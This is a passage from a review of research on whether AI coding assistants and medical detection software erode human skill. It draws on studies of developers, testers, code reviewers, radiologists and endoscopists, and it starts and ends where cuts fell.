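| Pattern | What people did | People | Time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
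| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three patterns averaged 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged 69%, about the same as the average for people with no AI. So the better ways of using the assistant seem to have neither harmed learning nor helped it much. The 86% comes from only two people.

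Participants chose how to use the AI, so the table can't show that a person who scored 24% would have scored 65% by asking different questions. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more curious about Trio. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may already have been struggling, which would explain both the requests and the low scores.

In one smaller comparison, people who typed out the AI's code by hand took longer than those who pasted it and scored no better. This suggests that spending more time doesn't by itself improve scores.

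### Learning, not loss

Nobody in this experiment knew Trio at the start, so Shen and Tamkin measured failure to acquire skill rather than loss of it, although they write of an "erosion" of understanding. Their results suggest that this is a problem for experienced testers as well as newcomers. An experienced tester who moves to a new product also has to learn how it works, and could fail to do so while keeping every skill learned before.

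The quiz came right after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted a week or whether the AI users would have caught up once they needed Trio again. They also had little reason to learn the library, since they were paid a flat $150, were told to finish as fast as possible, and had no job that depended on it. A developer who expected to maintain the code might have asked more questions about it.

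GPT-4o in a chat window is also a much weaker tool than the coding agents that companies use now. An agent edits the files, runs the program and fixes many of its own errors. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because agents leave them less to do, but their experiment didn't test this.

### Understanding a program that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web game, a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short examples of syntax, so they had to write the program themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

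There was no group without AI, partly because it is hard to stop people in such a group from using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite a warning.

Next, the students answered unexpected questions about their own programs from memory, apart from any snippets in the questions.

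| Question about the student's own program | Correct, with the agent | Correct, with the syntax chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in it? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50% on the second question, so the agent users could barely recognise their own programs, though recognising a program depends partly on memory. The last question, about how the program will behave, is closer to a tester's work, and the two groups did equally well on it. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question may have been too easy, or that agent users understood what the game did but not the code behind it. If the second explanation is right, relying on an agent would do more harm to people who review and debug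 code than to those who test a program from the outside.

The students then had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Everyone used the syntax chatbot. The two groups did about equally well, apparently because two effects cancelled out. In the researchers' statistical model, the agent users gained about 18 percentage points on this task from starting with more complete programs, but lost about 20 from their weaker understanding. These estimates rest on correlations, so they are only a rough guide.

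The agent also made it harder to judge a student's programming skill from the finished game. Among the chatbot users, students who did better on a background quiz built better games. Among the agent users, quiz scores did not predict the quality of the game, but they still predicted how well the student understood the code. A manager who looked only at the games would not have known who could take over if the agent failed.

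How the students used the agent seemed to matter here too. Seven at least sometimes accepted its changes one file at a time, and they averaged 78% on the questions. Six sometimes accepted changes without reviewing them, and they averaged 62%. But those seven had also done better on the background quiz, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average of about 84%. Asking for explanations went with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, but not here. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 64%, about the same as those who just pasted in the task's wording.

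### Finding faults in code written with AI

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured something closer to testing. Their 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java program alone, wrote another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The programs did tasks such as converting percentages to grades and calculating invoices.

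The researchers then planted four faults in each program the participant had produced, and five in a ready-made version of the third program. Many were small changes to conditions or arithmetic, like the postage fault. Participants looked for the faults by reading the code, using a description of what the program should do.

| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with the assistant | Had not seen it before |
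|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write the program | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking for them | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Marked places that were not faults | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Oertel and colleagues describe the difference between the first two columns as 11% more faults in relative terms, which is 8.5 percentage points in absolute terms. In their main statistical test, which combined speed and accuracy, people took about 42 seconds per fault in code written with the assistant and 33 seconds in code they had written alone. The result only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.043).

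With the assistant, participants spent ten minutes less on programming and half a minute more on searching, but they missed 20 out of every 100 faults instead of 11 or 12. The recordings show no sign that they used any of the saved time for checking, and they ran the tests about as often with the assistant as without it. Ten participants said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them summed it up as "tests pass, zap, done".

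The comparison may favour self-written code. Participants said they recognised 59% of the faults they found in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in code written with the assistant. Remembering the original helps when somebody else has since altered the code, but it would help much less with the programmer's own mistakes, because the line they remembered would already be faulty.

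The result also means different things for developers and separate testers. A developer who switches to an assistant moves from the first column to the second and finds fewer faults. A separate tester usually works on code that somebody else wrote, which is already the situation in the third column. A comparable loss for that tester would come from handing over the tests to AI and no longer knowing what they check or why.

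Participants were often aware of what they didn't know. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions. Oertel and colleagues' participants rated their understanding before they looked for faults, and those who gave higher ratings found faults faster. These results are only mildly reassuring about Macnamara and colleagues' warning that people may not notice their skills fading, because it is much easier to notice that you don't understand a program written half an hour ago than to notice a decline over several years.

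Results for work on existing programs are more mixed. In *Faster but not wiser* (2026), as summarised by Oertel and colleagues, 15 people worked on an existing program with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot improved their performance on the tasks, but their understanding of the program got neither better nor worse. People who frequently checked results as they went tended to understand the program better. Oertel and colleagues also cite a small experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues, in which 21 people showed no major difference in understanding with and without AI. However, participants who let the AI direct the work did well only while they had it.

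Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, observed ten experienced developers using Copilot on an unfamiliar program. For eight of them, success on the tasks matched understanding of the solution. One of the other two passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, and the other passed few but explained it well. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its own work came from the groups that spent the least time testing it themselves. Ten people are too few to establish a pattern, but a company might want to watch for this one, because asking the agent for a check can leave developers feeling that they have checked the work themselves.

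### When AI replaces practice

The experiments so far lasted a few hours at most, and people chose how to use the AI. This self-selection also weakens the logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, where it compares people who asked for AI (3.42 items a minute afterwards) with those who didn't (3.86).

The study also randomly assigned its 124 participants to work without AI, with AI that deducted 0.18 points per request, or with AI that deducted 0.1 points. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each request revealed the correct position of one object in the puzzle. Between the first phase and the last, the no-AI group improved by 1.95 items a minute, the 0.18-point group by 1.66, and the 0.1-point group by 1.32. This pattern is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the no-AI and 0.1-point groups passes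 only a lenient statistical test. All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the 0.1-point group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the no-AI group.

Once the researchers controlled for initial ability, the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of requests did not. Each extra minute of solo work in the 20-minute AI phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers afterwards. Someone who works on a puzzle for two minutes before asking for help gets some practice, while someone who asks immediately gets almost none, even though both make one request. However, people chose how long to work alone, so persistence could explain both the solo work and the improvement.

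Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for the same distinction in several years of data on 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for ratings. Yao separates AI that replaces practice, by solving the problem for the learner, from AI that supplements it, by explaining and checking while the learner does the work. Both produce correct programs, so the difference shows only when the learner has to program without AI.

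Yao could not see who used AI and had to infer it from practice records. The assumed signs of AI use were solving more problems on the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem, and making fewer quick retries after an error. Some of the users had reached the finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI and supervise contestants in person.

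Among users who had not reached those finals, those with stronger signs of AI use after ChatGPT's release improved slightly more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these signs was associated with gaining about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. Finalists showed no significant slowdown. Among collegiate finalists who had started competing after Copilot's launch, those whose practice shifted further towards the signs of AI use were on higher-scoring teams, though this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

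Yao suggests that the supervised qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI replace their practice, while those who get through used it as a supplement and benefited. The pattern fits this explanation, but it might fit others too. Good programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt, so the supposed signs of AI use may partly measure skill. The shift in practice did not line up neatly with the release of Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces doesn't supervise its own contests, so some of the ratings may reflect AI use.

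Yao describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that controlled how AI helped high-school students with mathematics. An ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48% but lowered their grades by 17% on an exam taken without AI. A version designed to give hints also raised practice grades, without that loss on the exam. This is better evidence that the manner of use matters than the six patterns in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, because the researchers decided how the tool would help.

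Yao also cites a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers, one of the few to follow professionals for so long. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. If testers responded the same way, AI could help a company's experienced staff and some of its newcomers while other newcomers fell behind, and the team's average would not show this.

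### Showing people how much they rely on AI

A company could restrict what its tools do, as with the hint-giving tutor, but people under pressure may get round the restriction. *Designing Against Deskilling* tested a less restrictive remedy, metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to think about their own thinking. The 704 participants practised fraction arithmetic, most of them with an AI assistant. By default, the assistant explained how to approach a problem, but it gave the complete answer to anyone who asked.

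Between exercises, some participants saw a message describing how much help they had asked for so far and what this meant for their skill. It also prompted them to consider how well they understood the method before continuing. Some participants could also earn more points by relying less on the AI. A correct answer earned 10 points with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

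The feedback roughly halved the odds that people would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about half (odds ratio 1.51). As a hypothetical example, if people would otherwise have requested the answer to 50% of the exercises and got 60% of the test right, the feedback would change those figures to 32% and 69%. The researchers found no evidence that the reward changed either result.

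The message's success is somewhat surprising because instructions had failed to prevent automation bias in the experiments Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed. The message may have worked because it described what each person had done, whereas a general instruction to be careful is easy to agree with and ignore. The fractions experiment also dealt with a different problem, since people were asking for answers too readily rather than failing to notice wrong ones.

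A test-generation tool could give similar feedback, for example by telling a tester that they had accepted the last 40 expected values without working out any themselves. It is uncertain whether this would help. Participants in the experiment knew they were there to practise, but a tester facing a release deadline is trying to finish the work and may keep accepting values just as quickly.

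## Workplace records and surveys of testers and developers

Company records, unlike most of the experiments, cover years of real work, but they usually show how many changes staff make, not how many faults they miss. Researchers can use surveys to ask testers and developers whether they have lost skill, but they may not know.

### Twice as many changes at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can review before someone merges them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests made by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

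The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

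The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Human reviewers couldn't keep up, and the company filled the gap mainly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | about 39% | about 21% |
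| People approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026, and the number that no person reviewed rose from roughly 11 to 99.

It is less clear that reviewers lost practice. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If commenting is a fair measure of practice, reviewers got as much as before. But a reviewer can approve without comment after either a careful reading or a quick glance, and the records don't show which.

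Reviewers also didn't treat AI-written code more leniently than other code. After the target was set, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

### What a flat revert rate leaves out

The share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

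The revert rate is weak evidence about missed faults, because developers can revert only the faults they notice. Suppose 4 in every 100 changes contain a fault, and developers notice and revert 2 of them. Later, 8 in every 100 contain a fault, and developers notice and revert only a quarter of them. The revert rate is still 2 in every 100, but missed faults have tripled from 2 to 6. Deskilling could itself keep the revert rate low, since less skilled people notice fewer faults.

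Developers also fix many faults without reverting anything. A developer would probably correct the postage fault, for example, in a new pull request, which counts as a bug fix. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They take this as a sign that developers were doing real work and not just splitting it into smaller pieces. But they had no records of reported problems, so they can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

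In the two weeks after an AI-labelled change merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, though the check would miss any fault that took longer to appear or that a colleague fixed.

### Conflicting records from other projects

Researchers can compare many teams using the public records of open-source projects, but their results on human review are conflicting. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments, on average, than human-written ones.

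*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. The number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of pull request, including those with no trace of AI, which suggests reviewers were paying less attention. But the measure would also fall if changes got longer, as they did at the company He and colleagues studied, where the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

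How reviews are counted can reverse a comparison between agent-written and human-written code. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen close to 14%, about the same as for human-written ones, but the only person who examined the agent-written code was often the developer who had set the agent to work. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

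*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Cursor is a code editor with an AI agent that can change many files at once. At first, adopters added several times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months.

Other effects lasted. Static analysis, in which a program scans code for likely problems without running it, produced 30% more warnings. Complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by about 42%. Much of both increases came from the projects having more code. In a model that adjusted for this growth, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%.

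Code can trigger warnings or be complex and still be correct. But complex code usually gives testers more conditions and combinations to consider, so they may find a smaller share of its faults even if their skill hasn't changed.

The speed gain faded in the Cursor projects, whereas at the company it grew over at least nine months. In He, Miller and colleagues' model, complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out the gain, so they suspect that many open-source developers became frustrated and stopped using Cursor. The company's developers had newer models and an employer who expected them to persist. Half of the Cursor projects had three or fewer contributors, so probably few had separate testers.

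### Developers' accounts of their own work

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed the same 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and April 2025. In the April survey, 82% of respondents said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. Over the six months, the engineers shifted effort from creating software to checking it.

Engineers still felt that AI reduced the time they spent on testing. On a five-point scale where 3 means "about the same" amount of time, the average rose from 2.52 to 2.77 for testing and from 2.93 to 3.16 for reviewing. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the overall balance between creating and checking did shift significantly.

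Some engineers had become less careful. One said that six months earlier they had been much more cautious and had checked more facts. This could be a sign of automation bias or a reasonable response to better tools. Another engineer, however, reported spending more time considering whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable. A third participant complained that with AI "you get a working solution, but not understanding why and how it may work". The questionnaires also asked about skill development, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

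In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026) asked 48 people, 33 of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements about programming with and without AI. The table shows five of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

| Statement, in short | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| I step through code with a debugger | 2.69 | 3.92 |
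| I review other people's pull requests | 3.25 | 3.92 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 3.73 | 2.85 |
| I find and fix bugs | 4.04 | 4.15 |
| I write unit tests by hand | 3.48 | 3.40 |

The differences in the first three rows are statistically significant. A debugger lets a person run a program one line at a time to see where it goes wrong. People who use it less get less practice at tracing a fault to its cause, which fits Shen and Tamkin's finding that AI users fell furthest behind on debugging questions. The average rating for writing unit tests barely changed, but only because the 15 people who rated it lower with AI offset the 17 who rated it higher. Another 16 gave it the same rating.

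Experienced programmers reported larger differences than beginners. They may have changed their habits more, or they may just have had a clearer basis for comparison. Twelve of the 14 people with less than five years' experience had spent at most two years programming without AI.

These answers describe how people think they work, and people can misjudge this badly. Vella and Blincoe cite a randomized trial in which AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. People may also be wrong about whether their skills are fading. Even an accurate report of using a debugger less shows only that someone is practicing less, which doesn't establish that they have lost ability.

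### Why reviewers say the work is getting harder

Agarwal and colleagues tried to explain the conflicting records by collecting what practitioners had written about code review. They took a random sample of 3,100 documents from 2025 and 2026 (1,837 Reddit threads and 1,263 articles). A language model labelled the claims in each document, and the researchers used the labels to build a theory of 67 relationships between factors such as workload, attention and skill.

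According to the theory, AI lets developers produce code faster than colleagues can read it, so reviewers either skim or spend more of the week reviewing and become tired and less motivated. One engineer felt more drained after a few hours of reading AI-written code than after writing code for twice as long. AI-written code also tends to look polished, which can make reviewers less suspicious of it.

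A reviewer can ask a human author why the code handles a case in a certain way, but if an agent wrote it, there may be nobody who knows. The reviewer then has to work out the code's purpose before judging whether the code achieves it. For the postage rule, a reviewer who sees `total > 50` needs to know whether somebody chose to exclude €50 or never thought about it.

Some reviewers respond by distrusting AI-written code and reading every line, which makes their reviews deeper but slower. In the theory, a company policy that requires careful review has the same two effects, so some practitioners recommend requiring it only for risky changes.

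In the theory, skill can also decline over time. Reviewers learn by reading code closely, so if a heavy workload makes them skim, they learn less and review less well in future. They also write less code themselves, and one practitioner asked, "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Other practitioners argued instead that checking AI-written code trains people to spot subtle bugs.

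As part of their theory, the researchers claim that AI assistance raises reviewers' skill, by which they mean that the same person finds more problems or works faster with the tool. This claim does not cover how well reviewers perform without the tool.

Agarwal and colleagues present all of this as a theory for others to test. The documents overrepresent outspoken early adopters and companies that sell AI tools, and a language model may have written some of them. A claim repeated by thousands of people can still be false, particularly if they read the same forums. The analysis is not fully independent of the company and Cursor studies, because all three come largely from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University.

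*Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes more directly what reviewers want. Its 239 respondents, from 31 countries, were willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a clear purpose and limited scope, if somebody had tested it beyond the automatic checks, and if an identifiable person would answer questions and maintain the code later. When these conditions aren't met, the reviewer has to work out the purpose and do the testing, so the contributor saves time by leaving that work to the reviewer.

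A contributor who explains and tests a change before submitting it practises both skills. If the contributor submits the agent's output without doing either, the reviewer gets that practice instead, though an overloaded reviewer may not have time to do this work properly.

### What testers report

Testers' concerns about automation are older than language models. *Stuck in Limbo with Magical Solutions*, a 2020 conference paper by Evans, Porter and colleagues, draws on accounts of test tools from 117 people. The researchers expected to hear mainly about technical problems and hard-to-use tools. About a third of the testers reported problems with their tools, but many also described how automation affected them emotionally.

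Some testers feared for their jobs. At industry conferences in 2019, testers told the researchers that their employers had dismissed all their testers in an attempt to automate testing completely. Others objected to the term "test automation". The testing consultants James Bach and Michael Bolton distinguish checking, which is routine enough for a machine, from testing, which they consider skilled intellectual work that only people can do. They worried that managers who confuse the two would undervalue the skilled work.

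The paper also argues that automation can spoil the mix of tasks in a job. It cites a 1990s study that found testing and quality roles to be both the most boring and the most overstimulating in information technology. If a tool automates only the boring tasks, testers are left with difficult work all the time. The optimists' plan to move testers up to harder work has this drawback even if testers keep their skills.

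Evans and colleagues offer one reason to expect testers to resist automation bias: their job is to challenge automation rather than trust it. But the paper reports interim results about motivation and experience, and didn't measure whether testers noticed their tools' mistakes. More recent surveys, such as the one by Dasanayake and colleagues, have recorded how testers use AI and how far they trust it, but not how well they would test without it.

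*How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman, 2025) reports an observational study of 12 students at Delft University of Technology who wrote tests for two short text-processing functions. The students had passed a testing course and could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) as they liked. The paper identifies four strategies, which differ in whether the idea for a test came from the student or ChatGPT and in which of them wrote it.

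Neither the strategy nor the style of prompting had a significant effect on how many planted faults the tests caught, but with 12 students, the study could have detected only a very large effect. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a test that expected the initials of "HelloWorld" to be "HW". The function treats this as a single word, so the test was corrected by hand to expect "H", which is the kind of check that the postage fault requires.

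Reliance could also grow within a session. One pilot participant found ChatGPT accurate on the first task and gave it a more central role in the second. Ardic and colleagues also cite a study by Mezzaro and colleagues in which students who relied heavily on an AI assistant wrote fewer effective tests and learned less. Weaker students may have relied on it more in the first place.

### Whether newcomers still get practice

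Junior developers learn partly from colleagues' comments on their code. At the company with the productivity target, the share of pull requests with a human comment nearly halved, but each developer submitted about twice as many pull requests. By a rough calculation, the average developer received human comments on about nine pull requests a month, up from eight. This average covers everyone from beginners to managers, so the figure for newcomers may be higher or lower.

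Newcomers may also get less help if reviewers can't tell whether they wrote or understand the code they submit. Respondents to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* looked for newcomers who took part visibly in the review, for instance by answering questions. Some said they changed how they mentored when they couldn't see a person taking responsibility for the work. A newcomer who uses AI heavily but understands the resulting code could still lose help.

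Other newcomers may never get a testing job. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The figure covers many occupations, so it doesn't show how many junior testers companies are hiring. If companies hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn to test at work, even if those hired learn as much as ever. The shortage of experienced testers would appear only years later.

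Remote work, rather than AI, may explain the gap in junior hiring, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI are computer work that people can do from home. Beginners are harder to train remotely, so a company with remote staff might prefer experienced applicants even if it uses no AI. Researchers could test this by comparing junior hiring for the same AI-exposed jobs at remote and office-based companies. If remote work is the main cause, the gap should be much smaller at the office-based companies.

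## Evidence from radiology and endoscopy

Hospital data give some evidence of how well people work without AI, which company records and surveys don't measure. Hospitals routinely record what each doctor finds, and in a few places researchers have kept counting those findings after the AI was switched off. Radiologists, who read medical images, and endoscopists, who examine the inside of the body with a camera, also do something like a tester's job, because they search a lot of normal material for something rare. Software now marks places that deserve a closer look.

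### Breast screening with fewer readings

The strongest evidence that such software helps comes from a Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI, which gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The radiologists also received advice from the AI while they read (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

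With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. These figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews all three published analyses of the trial. Reading fell because most examinations no longer had a second reader. Standard reading of 100 examinations takes 200 readings, and a 44% cut leaves 112, enough to read every examination once and about 12 of them a second time.

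Finding more cancers isn't automatically better, since some would never have made the woman ill. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. These are the closest medical equivalent of faults that customers report after a release. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that MASAI had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

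The trial met its aim of showing that reading with AI is not meaningfully worse, but it didn't establish a reduction in interval cancers. Its margin of error runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, calls the fall non-significant. A press release carried by ecancer, *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presents the result as a 12% reduction.

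The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Radiologists using AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. The rest may have been cancers that a later screening round would have caught, or cancers that would never have caused harm. The panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. None of the three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

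The radiology studies also didn't test radiologists without AI after a period of using it. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched four databases in mid-2026 for studies of doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI. Its only example is from colonoscopy, and it identifies no before-and-after study of radiologists' unaided reading. The search could have missed one, because a single author selected the studies and the review leaves out two relevant colonoscopy studies. For now, the radiology studies show what people can do with AI and how they behave when it is wrong, but not whether they lose skill.

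### When the software is wrong

Long before the current AI systems, radiologists had software called computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious places on mammograms. US clinics had used it widely for years when Lehman and colleagues (2015) found that it did not make radiologists' readings more accurate. A tool can therefore become routine before anyone has established that it helps. MASAI's result is much better, so the older software's failure is not evidence of what current AI can find.

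Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI, that was sometimes deliberately wrong. Both beginners and very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, although the experienced ones were less affected.

This experiment measures automation bias directly, unlike the code review experiment with GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that readers also did worse when an AI missed a cancer, and that doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice from a model. In software testing, a generated test that wrongly expects €5 postage on a €50 order corresponds to wrong advice, and a set of generated tests that never checks a €50 order corresponds to a missed cancer. The medical studies suggest that both would mislead people. But these studies were small or took place in artificial conditions,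 and radiologists may check less carefully when they know that no patient depends on the answer.

A second reader protects patients only by noticing what the first one misses. *Performance across different versions* compared an older and a newer version of the same AI on mammograms from Norway. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share that received the AI's highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Among interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, it stayed at about 45%, though some of these may not have been visible at screening, so 100% isn't a realistic target. The new version improved mainly on cancers that radiologists were already finding. A company that judges a new testing tool by the bugs its testers once caught could see a similar improvement and mistake it for better protection against the bugs they miss.

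### How AI helps in a colonoscopy

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and, while withdrawing it, looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI analyzes the same video and draws a box around anything that might be a polyp, the general term for such growths. Doctors judge one another by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 136 doctors whose rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of later cancer.

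If a doctor's patients stay much the same, a falling adenoma detection rate means that the doctor is missing more adenomas, even if nobody knows how many. If the patients change, the rate can fall without any decline in the doctor's skill.

Across 44 randomized trials that Spadaccini and colleagues summarise, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In trials that examined each patient twice, it cut the share of adenomas missed the first time from 35.3% to 16.1%. Much of the gain came from very small growths, which seldom become cancer. In one study where a second observer could see the AI's output but the doctor couldn't, the AI added only about 1.1% to detection. Part of the benefit in other trials may therefore come from how doctors behave when they know which patients are getting the AI.

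### A fall at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics began using an AI polyp detector in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared those colonoscopies with ones from the three months before the clinics introduced the AI. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

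All 19 doctors were experts, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each and an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before they began using AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The clinics' work changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more often male, which would raise it. Adjusting for both hardly changed the result, but it could not account for unrecorded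 differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. Busier doctors may also have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

The results on AI days add to this doubt. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, more than they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4% they had found before AI was introduced. If the patients were comparable and the AI helped, the rate should have been above 28.4%, unless the doctors' own searching had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this happened. They add that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had also grown used to it. But a change in patients or workload would explain the same numbers without deskilling, and the drop from 28.4% to 25.3%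 could also be chance.

The fall was also very uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 male doctors, and the men's drop was small enough to be chance. Rates fell furthest at the clinics where they started highest. Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, because people who do unusually well in one period tend to do less well in the next. Budzyń and colleagues accept that it may have contributed. The doctors found about six advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. These are more likely to become cancer than other adenomas, so if the doctors were missing more growths, they were probably missing the less dangerous ones.

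#### Skill or attention?

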